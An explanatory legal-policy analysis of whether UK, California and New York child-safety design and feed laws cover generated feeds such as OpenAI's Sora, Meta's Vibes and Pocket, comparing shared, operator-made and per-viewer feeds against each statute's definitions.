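# Do Platform Design Duties Fit Generated Feeds?

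## Generated feeds, and the laws written for recommender feeds

A generated feed is an app's stream of videos, images or other posts made by a generative AI model. OpenAI and Meta each launched one in September 2025. Recommender feeds, which are far more common, consist of existing posts that software chooses and orders for each user by predicting what that user will engage with. Examples include TikTok's For You page and the main feeds of Instagram, Facebook and YouTube.

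Since 2020, lawmakers in places including the UK, California and New York have imposed design duties on online services. These duties govern how a company builds a service rather than which content it must take down. Depending on the law, a company may have to give children's accounts protective default settings, avoid endless scrolling, or write a risk assessment describing how the service could harm its users and what the company will do about it. Nearly all of these laws date from when feeds mostly carried what people had uploaded. If the company's own model makes each item as the viewer scrolls, there may be no uploader and no stock of posts, and some of the duties may have nothing to apply to.

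### How a recommender feed works

A California law known as SB 976 restricts personalized feeds for minors, and Meta, TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube, sued to stop it. The judge had to establish how their feeds pick posts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), dated August 5, describes the process from sworn declarations by the companies' witnesses. (A preliminary injunction would have blocked the law while the case went on.)

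The process starts from a pool of posts that users have uploaded. YouTube hosts 20 billion videos, and users add hundreds of hours of video every minute. Before any ranking, and regardless of who is watching, moderation systems remove posts that break the company's written rules and demote or label others. Meta filters out sexual and otherwise objectionable images at this stage. TikTok keeps videos that violate its guidelines out of the pool for the For You feed.

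Personalization comes next. For one user and each candidate post, the software estimates how probable various reactions are. Meta's witness listed models called p(like), p(comment) and p(video completion), where p(like) is the probability that this user will like this post, and said that recommender systems across the industry use similar ones. The models work from what the user has done on the platform before, together with demographic information. The system then merges the predictions into one ranking score, and the feed shows posts in the order of their scores. The companies' formulas are more elaborate, but a weighted sum gives the idea:

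$$\text{score} = w_1 \cdot p(\text{like}) + w_2 \cdot p(\text{comment}) + w_3 \cdot p(\text{video completion})$$

With invented weights of 1, 4 and 2, a video with probabilities of 0.10, 0.01 and 0.60 scores 1.34 and ranks above one with probabilities of 0.20, 0.05 and 0.30, which scores 1.00. If the weight on completion drops from 2 to 0.5, the second video ranks higher, with 0.55 to the first video's 0.44. The software computes the probabilities, but people choose its goal. YouTube's vice president of engineering told the court that the goal was "long-term user satisfaction". The companies also argued that their employees chose to set user engagement as an objective.

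The software then adds whatever the user does with the post to the history it uses for its next predictions. It can only search existing posts for the one this user is most likely to finish, and it never alters them, so a person with an unusual taste gets a good feed only if enough uploaders share that taste.

### Recommenders that use generative models

Engineers have also begun to put generative models inside recommender feeds. The name they use, "generative recommender", can be misleading, because these systems retrieve existing posts. Each post gets a code a few numbers long, and similar posts get similar codes. The model takes the codes of the posts a user has watched and generates a likely next code, much as a language model generates the next word. The system then fetches the post with that code. Sometimes the model generates a code that matches no post, and the system has to discard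 it.

Everything the viewer sees in that case still comes from an uploader, so this is a recommender feed with a different engine. Its difference from a generated feed matters when reading the legal material, where people confuse the two. The introduction to the SB 976 order links the spread of recommendation-based feeds to "generative artificial intelligence and machine learning", but the pipelines the judge then describes only select and rank.

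### Three kinds of generated feed

Generated feeds differ in who prompts the model, and when.

In a **shared generated feed**, users prompt a model and post the results, and a recommender ranks the posts for everyone else. Almost all of the pipeline stays the same, since the company can still remove rule-breaking items from the pool and rank the rest with the same kind of score. But the company now also supplies the tool for making posts, so it can refuse a prompt. YouTube can take a video down but cannot stop somebody from filming it. OpenAI made some use of this ability with its video app, Sora. According to NPR's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026), the company cracked down on AI clips of Martin Luther King Jr., Michael Jackson and other public figures, but only after family estates and an actors' union protested.

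In an **operator-made feed**, the company generates a pool of items and a recommender ranks them. The items still exist before anyone scrolls, so staff can inspect them in advance. The company is the only author, and it decides how large the pool is and what goes in. It can also make more of whatever scored well last week, so the recommender's predictions begin to influence what gets made as well as what gets shown. A viewer might not notice the difference between this and a shared generated feed, since a clip looks the same whether a stranger or the company typed the prompt.

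A **per-viewer feed** has no standing pool of posts. The model generates each item for one viewer as they scroll, using data about that viewer, and nobody else need ever see it. Roughly, software turns the viewer's history into a prompt or feeds it straight into the model, the model makes a clip, and an automatic filter has a moment to check it. The viewer watches to the end or swipes away, and the next prompt changes accordingly. A prediction such as p(video completion), which a recommender feed uses to choose among existing posts, here guides the generation of the next one. In one variant, the model makes five clips and the software shows the viewer the one it scores highest, so a pool of five exists for a few seconds and the other four are never shown. No reviewer can look at an item beforehand and no other user can report it, so most of the protection must come from the model and the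 automatic filter.

The line between an operator-made feed and a per-viewer feed is not sharp. A company might generate clips for an audience of a hundred thousand people with similar habits, then for a thousand, then for ten, and end up with a per-viewer feed without ever having decided to build one.

### What has been on the market

Most of the products that have reached the public are shared generated feeds.

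OpenAI released the Sora app in September 2025, alongside a video model called Sora 2. Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption* quotes the launch post, which described a social app where users create clips, remix one another's, browse a customizable feed, and use a feature called cameos to put themselves or consenting friends into a scene. Sora reached the top of Apple's App Store chart. On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would discontinue the app, the website and the programming interface. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reported that Sora was using a great deal of scarce computing power and that the company wanted to narrow its focus. A planned deal in which Disney would have licensed more than 200 characters to OpenAI and invested $1 billion in the company ended at the same time, before any money changed hands.

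Vibes, Meta's equivalent, has lasted longer. Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) announced it that same September as an early preview in the Meta AI app and on meta.ai. It was a feed of short AI videos "from creators and communities" that would become more personalized over time. Users could start a video from scratch or remix one from the feed, then post the result to Vibes, Instagram or Facebook. By February 2026 Meta was testing a separate app, according to eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone ‘Vibes’ App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026). That app has since been released. Meta's help page *How your profile and content are shared* lists four places where one profile and its posts appear: the Meta AI app, the Vibes app, meta.ai and vibes.ai. The Android app's store listing was updated on July 28, 2026, according to *Vibes*, a page on the app-tracking service AppGoblin.

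Only AI-generated videos may go on Vibes, but Meta lets people make them by animating a picture they upload or editing a video they already have. This makes it harder to say whether a post is a user's upload or the model's product. A remixed clip may also draw on several users and several prompts.

Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business, argued in the weeks after launch that Meta had built Vibes for people who want to watch passively, while OpenAI had built Sora for people who want to make and share clips. Its writer preferred Vibes but conceded that the public clearly did not. Sora fans told him that the main appeal was getting absorbed in making videos. This is one analyst's impression from the opening weeks, but it points to a kind of use that the recommender pipeline does not describe, since no ranking takes place while a person rewrites a prompt.

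Shared generated feeds have also moved beyond video. In July 2026 Meta launched Pocket, an app in which users describe a small game or interactive toy and an AI model writes the code for it. These "gizmos" react to touch, can use the phone's camera and photo library, and appear in a social feed where others can play them (Gangwar 2026, *Meta's new app is basically social media for vibe-coded games and experiences*). The app was live across the US by August 21 (Constantin 2026, *Meta's Pocket app is now live across the US*). Pocket came from the team behind an earlier app, Gizmo, whom Meta had hired in March.

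Operator-made content has a shorter record. In September 2023, Meta (2023) introduced 28 AI characters, some with the faces of well-known people, and gave them profiles on Facebook and Instagram. Meta managed the profiles and made their images. Their posts were scattered among human ones and never made up a whole feed. 404 Media later found that users had almost universally ignored the profiles, that Meta had deleted many of them, and that none had posted since April 2024.

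Something similar may be happening in Vibes. According to a Meta help page, users there can follow other people or "AI profiles", which can also post to the feed. The page does not specify who runs the AI profiles. Vibes remains a shared generated feed if users set them up, but if Meta does, part of the feed is made by the operator, and users would have no obvious way to tell which part.

Sora, Vibes and Pocket show viewers what some profile has already posted, so they are not per-viewer feeds. Two other products from large companies come closer. In September 2024 Meta announced a test that placed AI images in people's Facebook and Instagram feeds. The images were made for the individual user, based on their interests or current trends, and the user could swipe for more in real time. The test came close to the per-viewer feed defined above, though the images sat within an ordinary recommender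 feed. A year later OpenAI added Pulse to ChatGPT, which draws on a user's chats to prepare a finite set of written updates for them each day.

Cost is one likely reason nobody has made video this way at the scale of Sora or Vibes. A clip in a shared feed is generated once, however many people watch it. In a per-viewer feed, half an hour of ten-second clips would take 180 generations for a single viewer, and more if the system made spare candidates to choose from. OpenAI gave up Sora partly because it used so much computing power, even with a shared feed. The obstacle is much smaller for text and still images, and for video it shrinks as models become cheaper to run.

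### The laws

The two most relevant kinds of statute are design codes, which set design duties for services that children are likely to use, and feed laws, which restrict personalized feeds for minors. The UK's data protection regulator wrote an early and influential design code, the Children's Code, and California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act borrowed from it. Britain's Online Safety Act is a broad statute on illegal and harmful content, which a different regulator, Ofcom, enforces. It belongs to neither group, but it relies heavily on risk assessments and on how companies design their services.

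The feed laws are newer, and most of their duties are only now taking effect. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 976 on September 20, 2024 (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs California bill to limit ‘addictive’ social media feeds for kids*, 2024). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had signed the SAFE for Kids Act earlier that year. Its final rules came out on July 28, 2026, and Common Sense Media (2026), a children's advocacy group that had campaigned for the law, welcomed them that day. The Act takes effect on January 25, 2027, according to Inside Privacy (2026).

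California's second feed law, AB 1709, began as a complete ban on social media for the young, but legislators amended it to prohibit addictive design features for users under 16 instead, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that lobbied over the bill. The legislature passed it on August 31, 2026. KALW's *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids* (2026) lists endless scrolling and autoplaying video among those features, and reports that Meta had agreed to similar changes a week earlier in an $18 billion settlement with U.S. states. On September 10, Newsom enacted 13 bills on children's safety online, including the restriction on "addictive" social media, according to MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). The Long Beach Post (2026) had reported that AB 1709 would apply from January 2027.

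| Law | Date | Who is covered | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Children's Code | In force September 2020; companies had a year to comply | Online services that under-18s are likely to use | Put children's interests first in handling their data, with high-privacy defaults and profiling normally off |
| California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act | Signed September 2022; a federal court first blocked it in September 2023 | Businesses whose online services under-18s are likely to use | Assess risks to children and set high-privacy defaults |
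| UK Online Safety Act | Became law October 2023; child-safety duties from July 2025 | Mainly services that carry users' content, and search services | Assess and reduce the risks of illegal content and of harm to children |
| New York SAFE for Kids Act | Signed 2024; in effect January 25, 2027 | Platforms for which an addictive feed is a significant part of the service | No addictive feed or night-time notifications for minors without a parent's consent |
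| California SB 976 | Signed September 2024; age-check duties from January 2027 | Services for which an addictive feed is a significant part | No addictive feed for minors without a parent's consent |
| California AB 1709 | Passed August 2026; due to apply from January 2027 | Social media platforms with users under 16 | No addictive features, such as endless scrolling and autoplay, for those users |

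"Addictive feed" is a statutory term that means, roughly, a personalized feed of media that users generated or shared. The definition does not require evidence that anyone is addicted.

Five of the six laws were enacted before Sora and Vibes appeared. New York's attorney general finished the rules for the SAFE for Kids Act ten months after Vibes launched, but the statute itself dates from 2024. Only AB 1709 went through a legislature after generated feeds became a consumer product, and the features it restricts, endless scrolling and autoplay, can appear in an app whether people or models made the videos.

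## Which generated feeds the California and New York laws reach

SB 976, AB 1709 and New York's SAFE for Kids Act all define an addictive feed as one that shows media "generated or shared by users". That definition fits a feed where people post clips they have prompted a model to make. It mostly excludes feeds where the company's own model makes every item, including those generated separately for each viewer. AB 1709 may still apply to these feeds because it also restricts autoplay.

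### The definition in SB 976

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)* (2026), a staff analysis for a hearing on June 30, reproduces the definition of an addictive feed. It is an online service, or a portion of one, that displays "multiple pieces of media generated or shared by users", either together or one after another. The service must recommend, select or prioritize those pieces for a particular user, and must rely at least partly on "information provided by the user" or on other data linked to that person or their device. The definition has seven exceptions. A service comes under SB 976 if such a feed makes up a significant part of what it offers, unless its users interact only to trade or review products, or it runs the feed mainly for cloud storage.

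A series of ten-second clips is plainly multiple pieces of media. But a model could in principle produce one continuous video and keep altering it as the viewer reacts, and its operator could then argue that the video is a single piece of media, however long it runs.

The personal-information element is broad, since a single stored detail about the viewer is enough. EFF, a digital-rights group that opposed AB 1709, objects that the same wording in that bill covers virtually every working recommendation algorithm, including those that rely on whom a user follows. EFF overstates the point about follows, because one exception covers media by an author the user has expressly asked for, as long as video does not start by itself. It is right about recommendation in general, since any generated feed that adapts to its viewer uses this kind of information. SB 976 does not cover an operator-made feed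 that shows everyone the same clips in the same order, because that feed does not use such information.

Shared generated feeds and operator-made feeds both meet the selection element, because a recommender ranks their clips. Selection is harder to judge for per-viewer feeds. A per-viewer feed meets the element if the model makes five candidates and the software picks one. If the model makes a single clip and the software shows it, the company can argue that nothing was "selected" because there were no alternatives. A regulator would answer that the software chose the subject, style and length out of everything the model could have produced. Both readings are possible, but a per-viewer feed usually fails another element first.

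### Who generated the clip

In a shared feed of generated clips, it doesn't matter whether a person who prompts a clip has generated it. The definition covers media that users generate or share, and a person who posts the clip has shared it. Vibes therefore meets the definition whenever Meta personalizes the feed, as Sora would have.

Pocket, Meta's app for sharing small games, is a less certain case because its games may not count as "media". SB 976 defines media as text, audio, an image or a video, according to the copy of the statute that EPIC (2026) attached to a June letter about AB 1709. The games display images and may play sounds, and their code is text, so a court could fairly easily apply the definition to them. But Meta could argue that people don't ordinarily call a game a video or an image.

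The same copy of the statute defines "user" to exclude the operator and anyone "acting as an agent of the operator". SB 976 therefore doesn't reach an operator-made feed, because no user has generated anything when the company's staff or software writes the prompts. Creators whom a company pays to fill a new feed are a harder case that would depend on how closely the company directs them.

An operator could lose this exclusion quite easily. The definition requires multiple pieces from users but sets no minimum share, so a feed with a thousand company clips and a dozen user clips meets its literal terms. The AI profiles in Vibes therefore do not take that feed outside the law, whoever runs them. Reposting has a similar effect, because users have "shared" a company's clip if they can repost it and the recommender then shows it to their followers. A company that wants to stay outside SB 976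 would have to keep its own clips in a separate tab with no reposting, which would probably count as a separate "portion" of the service under the law.

Nobody posts anything in a per-viewer feed, so whether the laws reach one depends on the word "generated". Suppose first that software writes each prompt from the viewer's history. The natural reading is that the company generated the clip. A regulator might argue that the viewer generated it by supplying the data, but this argument is weak. "Information provided by the user" is already an element of the definition, and it would add little if supplying information counted as generating media.

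A viewer who types "a corgi surfing at sunset" into a box at the top of the feed has a much better claim to have generated the clip. People commonly say that they generated a picture with ChatGPT, and the viewer chose the subject, as somebody filming a dog chooses where to point the camera. But the model determines every frame, and the viewer receives the clip from the service instead of uploading it. SB 976 was also written in 2024, when "user-generated" was the usual term for whatever people uploaded. The regulations California has proposed so far will not settle the question, because the California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons* gives "addictive feed" and "user" the same meanings as the statute does.

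Section 230, a federal statute, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. A company that argues its own model generated a clip therefore weakens its claim to that protection.

### Prompts as requests

If a person who types a prompt does count as the generator, the company can still invoke the exception for media that the user "expressly and unambiguously requested". The user must have requested "the specific media" or media by a particular author, creator or poster. The exception also requires that the service not use other information about the user to choose the media, apart from a few permitted uses, and that audio or video not play automatically.

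A prompt is clearly an express request, but less clearly a request for specific media. The clip does not exist when the viewer types the prompt, and many different clips could fit it, whereas a request for a named video identifies one item. The company could reply that a clip made from a prompt is as specific to the request as media can be, and a court might agree.

The two conditions would decide most cases however "requested" is read. If the software adds the viewer's history to the typed words, so that the corgi turns up in the kind of clip this viewer usually finishes, it has relied on other information and the exception does not apply. The exception also does not apply if the clip starts as soon as the model has made it, so an autoplaying video feed falls outside it even when the viewer types a prompt. A service that used only the typed words and waited for the viewer to press play would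 have a good claim to the exception, but it would also be closer to an ordinary video generator than to a feed.

An app might generate a clip from a viewer's prompt and then keep generating variations. The viewer requested at most the first clip, so the exception for requested media would not cover the variations. Another exception covers the next item in a "preexisting sequence" from the same source, but variations the model has not yet made are not a preexisting sequence.

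Another exception could matter to a service that keeps no records. It applies when the information is not persistently associated with the user and does not concern earlier interactions with media "generated or shared by others". A feed where viewers type prompts and the software adapts to the last few minutes of swiping would meet the first condition if the company then deleted everything. It would meet the second only if "others" means other users and not the company, because viewers swipe on the company's clips. Under that reading, SB 976 would not cover the feed.

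### How AB 1709 came to list autoplay

AB 1709 repeats the SB 976 definition of an addictive feed nearly word for word, so that definition alone would reach the same generated feeds. But the bill also has a separate rule on autoplay, added in a rewrite halfway through its passage.

The version that the Assembly passed, 76 to 0, barred children under 16 from holding accounts on any service with an addictive feed as a significant part. It also defined an "addictive feature". The California Assembly's *AB 1709 (Lowenthal, et al.)* (2026), the floor analysis of the April 23 text, lists notifications, addictive feeds, endless scrolls, autoplay "and their functional equivalents", which included "any feature that learns from user information or behavior in order to prolong engagement". This nearly describes a per-viewer feed, and it does not require users to generate or share anything.

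In the April text, the ban depended on the term "covered platform", which in turn depended on "addictive feed" and its wording about users. The broader term "addictive feature" applied only where the bill let the Attorney General change which services counted as covered platforms. Without a regulation, then, the April text would not have reached per-viewer feeds either.

In a June 18 letter to the Senate's privacy committee, EPIC predicted that courts would strike down the account ban. Under the ban, a company that kept addictive feeds for adults would have had to expel children even if it switched those feeds off for every child. EPIC proposed dropping the ban and moving the long definition, including functional equivalents, into SB 976. The Attorney General would then choose which features to prohibit for minors.

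The amendments that the California Senate Judiciary Committee published for its June 30 hearing also turned the bill from an account ban into a restriction on features. A child under 16 may have an account as long as it has no addictive features. The amendments replaced the long definition of those features with three entries: an addictive feed, autoplay, and any other feature that the Attorney General defines by regulation as addictive. Endless scrolling, which the April text named and news coverage of the August vote still mentioned, is not listed separately.

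Staff attributed the narrowing to "good faith stakeholder concerns" but did not name the stakeholders or discuss the deleted phrases. One possible reason, inferred from the structure of the rewritten bill, is that the definition of an addictive feature changed from guidance for a regulator in April to a statement of the offence after June. The offence carried civil penalties of up to $50,000 for each affected minor if the violation was knowing and $25,000 if it was negligent. Under the old wording, companies would have had to guess which of their features were functional equivalents of autoplay and whether those features would foreseeably lead to compulsive use. Staff also defended the amended bill against a First Amendment challenge by arguing that children could still use the platform with certain features switched off. An open-ended list of features would probably have weakened that defence.

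So whether AB 1709 reaches generated feeds depends mostly on the word "autoplay." A platform may not provide an addictive feature to a user under 16, and autoplay is an addictive feature no matter who made the video. On that reading, AB 1709 reaches an operator-made feed or a per-viewer feed whose clips start by themselves.

There are two difficulties. The first is that AB 1709 does not define autoplay. New York does, in a separate law on warning labels for social media. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1520* gives the definition as "when content is automatically played without any manual input from a covered user". A feed that starts the next clip when one ends easily fits this definition. In most short-video apps, though, the next clip starts when the viewer swipes, which is a manual input, so a company could argue that the viewer started the clip. The better reading is probably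 that the viewer swiped to get the next item and the app played it on its own, but the New York wording allows both. California has no such definition, since SB 976 also uses "automatically played" in its exceptions without defining it.

The other difficulty is whether a service with no user posts can be a covered platform. The June amendments would have limited the term to social media platforms, plus anything the Attorney General added. Under California law, a substantial function of a social media platform must be to connect users, and the platform must let them build profiles, list their connections and post content for others to see. Vibes does these things. An operator-made feed with profiles, followers and comments might qualify as a social media platform even though no user makes a clip, but a per-viewer feed where each person watches alone would not. The enrolled text lacks the June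 limit, so a per-viewer feed can be covered through the autoplay route.

Covering services because they offer autoplay could also bring in many others, such as television streaming apps that start the next episode automatically, possibly as a significant part of the service. A company with a generated feed could point to those apps, and to legislative findings that are all about social media, and argue that the legislature cannot have meant the term so broadly. That argument is fairly strong, though it would help a per-viewer feed more than an operator-made one with comments and followers.

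Even if the autoplay argument is right, it addresses only part of the problem. Text and still images do not autoplay, and they are the cheapest to generate for one viewer at a time. A company with a video feed could comply by making under-16s tap to start each clip, while its model kept learning from which clips they tapped.

The two California laws also treat parental consent differently. SB 976 lets a parent consent to an addictive feed for anyone under 18, but AB 1709 makes no such allowance for children under 16. A 15-year-old with a parent's permission could therefore have a personalized Vibes feed under SB 976 but not under AB 1709. EFF had warned in general terms that the amended AB 1709 would conflict with SB 976.

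### What California's Attorney General can add

AB 1709 gives the Attorney General two powers that could bring generated feeds within its scope without a new statute. In consultation with a new e-Safety Advisory Commission, the Attorney General may define further addictive features by regulation, and may alter the scope of "covered platform" where necessary to reach services that make addictive features available to users under 16. For example, the Attorney General could reach per-viewer image feeds by defining as addictive any feature that generates media from a viewer's past behavior, then extending "covered platform" to the services that offer it.

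The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)* (2026) explained in April that the Attorney General could use the power over covered platforms to exclude services that have no addictive features for children under 16 and to add services that are "the functional equivalent in terms of risks". The June rewrite left that provision intact and may have strengthened the Attorney General's position. In April, a feature counted as addictive only if it was psychologically exploitative, intended to maximize engagement and likely to lead to compulsive use. The June version has no such test beyond the general purpose of protecting minors online, so the Attorney General could restore the deleted words about functional equivalents by regulation, although a company could challenge the regulation in court.

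The legislature's fiscal analysts expected the California Department of Justice to face substantial costs, partly because of the "complexity of 'covered platform' line-drawing", and the department could not estimate them. The department gave notice of its proposed SB 976 regulations on May 15, 2026, nearly 20 months after the governor signed the law, according to its *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026). Those regulations mainly concern age checks and parental consent. A regulation on generated feeds would raise newer questions and could easily take as long.

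### New York's rules

New York's statute has the same gap. The New York State Senate's *Section 1500* also defines an addictive feed in terms of media that users generated or shared. It differs slightly in referring to users of "a website" or another online service, which may mean that they need not be users of the service showing the feed. If so, the definition would cover an app that filled its feed with clips people had made and posted on someone else's service.

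The New York Attorney General's final rules remain limited to feeds of user-generated content. According to Inside Privacy, the personalization may be based on information persistently associated with the user or device, or on the user's earlier interactions with user-generated content, including on other platforms. A company could import a teenager's history from a recommender feed and use it to generate clips for that teenager. This would meet the rules' data criteria but fall outside the rules, because the clips are not user-generated. In *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark for Age Assurance* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen advises any service that prominently offers personalized feeds of user-generated content to check whether the rules apply to it, but gives no equivalent advice to services that generate their own content.

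The rules also set a numerical threshold for "significant part", which California has not done. The Act covers a platform if its monthly active users spend at least 20 percent of their time on addictive feeds over any six-month period. For a standalone app such as Vibes, the share would be close to 100 percent. The Meta AI app contains the same feed next to a chatbot, so its share could fall below 20 percent if people mostly chat.

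The test has an odd effect once a service adds a feed that the definition does not cover. Take an app whose average user spends 3 hours a month in a ranked feed of other people's clips and 7 hours on everything else. The share is

$$\frac{3}{3+7} = 30\%$$

and New York's Act applies. Now the company adds a per-viewer tab, and the average user spends another 6 hours a month there. If the definition does not cover that tab, its hours go into the total but not into the time spent on addictive feeds:

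$$\frac{3}{3+7+6} = 18.75\%$$

Over a six-month period with these figures, the app falls below the threshold, and the Act would also not cover the ranked feed of user clips that New York set out to restrict. The more time people spend on the generated feed, the more easily the app falls below the threshold. The Act might still apply if the app was above the threshold in an earlier six-month period, since "any" could mean that one such period is enough.

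NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and X, criticizes the threshold from the other side. Its *New York’s Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime* argues that no platform can measure the figure in advance, so the Attorney General decides afterwards who broke the law. This is not very persuasive for a large established app, because past use gives a good idea of where the share will be. The argument is stronger for new products. OpenAI announced the end of Sora about six months after its launch, and an app that short-lived might close before anyone had a full period to measure.

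Where the Act does apply, a platform must still let a minor whose parent withholds consent see the available content without the addictive feed. This is fairly easy with a shared generated feed, because the posts already exist and the platform can show them in date order.

### Coverage that does not depend on users' posts

The three feed laws could have defined feeds without referring to an uploader. EPIC's model design code for state legislators defines media as text, an image, a video or an audio recording, and an algorithmic feed as a stream or list of media that an automated system selects, ranks or arranges. Under the code, a covered business may not use a consumer's personal data to choose media for such a feed, apart from a short list of permitted uses, unless the consumer asks for it and an age check shows that they are an adult. The code covers operator-made feeds because its definitions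 do not depend on who made the media.

The model code also handles typed prompts better. It permits companies to use a consumer's request for a category of media, such as "cat videos," or for more items like the current one. Typing "corgis surfing" is a request for a category, so the company does not have to prove that the viewer asked for one specific clip, as it would under SB 976. But the exemption covers only the request, so the company could not also use the viewer's watch history.

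The model code raises the same doubt about whether a per-viewer feed involves selection, because it also applies to systems that "select, recommend, or prioritize" media. But its definition of such a system ends with "any other method of automated selection", which gives a regulator a better argument for covering these feeds than SB 976 does. Other provisions do not depend on selection. The code prohibits features intended to induce compulsive use and features that automatically play a video, except the next in a series that the user chose to start. It also prohibits continuously loading new media, but only within an algorithmic feed.

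A more serious weakness comes from limits EPIC put in its code to help it survive the First Amendment objections that California's design code had faced in court. The definition of a "design feature" excludes media, and the duty to assess features for the risk of compulsive use does not require a business to assess any media. In a recommender feed, feature and media are reasonably easy to tell apart, since the ranking system belongs to the company and the video to the uploader. In a feed generated for each viewer, the model can put whatever keeps that viewer watching into the clip itself, through its pace, its faces or an unresolved ending. A company could then say that its feed design was harmless and that anything compelling was in the media.

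No legislature has enacted EPIC's model as it stands, although it borrows heavily from Vermont's design code. To be covered by the model, a business must earn most of its revenue from online services, collect consumers' personal data, and offer a service that minors are reasonably likely to use. A service meets the last condition if it is directed at children or if minors make up at least 2 percent of its audience.

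California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act similarly applies to businesses whose online services, products or features children are likely to access. It does not require the content to come from users, so it covers all three kinds of generated feed if enough children are likely to use them. But little of the Act is in effect. In March 2026 the federal appeals court for California allowed the definition of who is covered, the provisions on estimating users' ages and the limits on precise location data to take effect. The provisions on profiling, dark patterns, other uses of children's data and risk assessments remained blocked, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Of the Act's provisions, the restriction on profiling would matter most to a per-viewer feed, which cannot work without a profile of its viewer. For now, the Act covers a service that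 generates videos for a 12-year-old, and the parts in force deal with how the company estimates the child's age and collects the child's location.

The table applies each text to the three products, assuming that the feed is personalized and that minors use it.

| Text | Shared generated feed | Operator-made feed | Per-viewer feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 976 | Yes, because users share the clips | No, unless users' posts or reposts appear in it | No if software writes the prompts; uncertain if the viewer types them |
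| California AB 1709 (under-16s) | Yes, as an addictive feed | Probably, if video autoplays | Arguably, if video autoplays; not for text or images unless the Attorney General adds them |
| New York SAFE for Kids Act | Yes, if addictive feeds take 20 percent or more of users' time | No, unless users' posts or reposts appear in it | No if software writes the prompts; uncertain if the viewer types them |
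| EPIC's model code (not law) | Yes | Yes | Yes for autoplay; the limit on personal data applies if generating a clip counts as selecting it |
| California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act | Yes, if children are likely to use it | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition, but the limits on profiling are blocked |

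## Which generated feeds the UK's rules reach

Two sets of UK rules apply to generated feeds. The Online Safety Act mainly governs content that users share with one another, so it covers Vibes but not most clips made by a company's own model. The Children's Code governs how online services use children's personal data, so it applies to all three kinds of generated feed, whoever made the clips. On paper, the Code is therefore more useful. But when the data protection regulator fined TikTok, Reddit and the owner of the image site Imgur over children's data, it acted on failures such as missing age checks and parental consent, not on feed design.

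### Clips that users share

The Online Safety Act applies to user-to-user services, search services, and services that publish pornography. A user-to-user service is one where a user may encounter content that another user has generated, uploaded or shared there. According to the law firm Winston Taylor's *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026), it is enough that users could encounter the content, even if none do and the person who posted it didn't mean others to see it.

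Ofcom first explained how the UK's rules apply to generative AI after users of a chatbot platform had made "virtual clones" of real people, including two teenagers who had died. In its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024), it took the position that AI-generated text, audio, images and videos are user-generated content once users share them on a user-to-user service. The same duties then apply as for human-made posts, whether the user made the item on the platform or brought it from elsewhere.

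Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) repeated this in December and listed what falls outside the Act. A chatbot is unregulated if people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, it does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornography. In February 2026, Ofcom (2026) applied the same reasoning to pictures and video. Pictures and video that a chatbot creates without searching the internet are generally outside the Act unless they are pornographic or users can share them with each other.

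A shared generated feed is therefore a user-to-user service, and its operator has the same duties for generated clips as for filmed ones. The operator could not avoid these duties by arguing that its model made the clip. Under section 55 of the Act, a user's content includes whatever the user generates or shares with software or an automated tool that the user has applied. Winston Taylor's lawyers read this to cover even a chatbot hired from another company, since the test is who applied the tool, not who controls it.

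The Act covers less of what happens on the screen where people make clips. A teenager might generate twenty versions of a clip and post one. If the app keeps the other nineteen private, they are one-to-one output on Ofcom's reading, and the duties on illegal and harmful content do not cover them. Some of Sora's keenest users reportedly cared more about making videos than watching them, so the Act would cover the clips they published but not most of what they spent their time on.

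### Clips that the company makes

The duties to act on illegal and harmful content concern user-generated content, and Winston Taylor's lawyers argue that a company's own output does not count. On their reading, the duties do not cover posts from an account the provider controls, such as Meta's own Instagram accounts, whether a person or a chatbot runs it. A company might have to consider such a tool when it assesses the risks of its service. But the Act defines the relevant risks by reference to illegal content and content harmful to children, and both definitions cover only users' content. The company could therefore describe its own clips in the assessment and still have no duty to act on them.

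This argument seems right on the text, and Ofcom's February statement supports it by equating user-generated content with content that users share with each other. But it is hard to tell the company's posts from the users'. Posts from the AI profiles in Vibes belong to users if users set up the profiles, because those users have applied a tool. If Meta runs the profiles, the posts are Meta's and the duties do not cover them. A user who reposts one of Meta's clips has probably shared it, so the duties would cover the repost.

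An operator-made feed can therefore fall outside most of the Act. If users only watch, it is not a user-to-user service. It is also exempt if users can communicate only by commenting on or reviewing the company's clips. If the operator adds private messages or user posts, the service comes under the Act, but the duties cover the messages and posts, not the company's clips. Adding a dozen user clips would also make it a user-to-user service, but of the clips in the feed, the safety duties would cover only those twelve. Under California's SB 976, the same twelve clips could bring the entire feed under the law.

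Per-viewer feeds are even further outside the UK's rules. A user-to-user service needs a second user who may encounter the clip, and a per-viewer feed has none. So it hardly matters in the UK whether a viewer who types a prompt has "generated" the clip, though that question could decide coverage in California and New York.

A generated feed that falls outside the UK's rules for user-to-user services could come under them if its operator reuses clips to save money. Generating video is expensive, so a company might store a clip that one viewer prompted and show it to others with similar tastes. If typing the prompt counts as generating the clip, those others would be encountering another user's content, and the company would be running a user-to-user service even if the person who typed the prompt had no idea anyone else would see the result. If software wrote the prompt, no user generated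 the clip, and the company could reuse it without becoming a user-to-user service.

A feed might also qualify as a search service. Ofcom's letter covers generative tools that search more than one website or database, including those that bring live internet results into their answers. A feed that turned the morning's news into short videos for each viewer could well do this. But Winston Taylor's lawyers note that the Act defines search results as content presented in response to a user's search request, and a viewer who only swipes has not requested anything. The case for coverage is much stronger if the viewer types a question.

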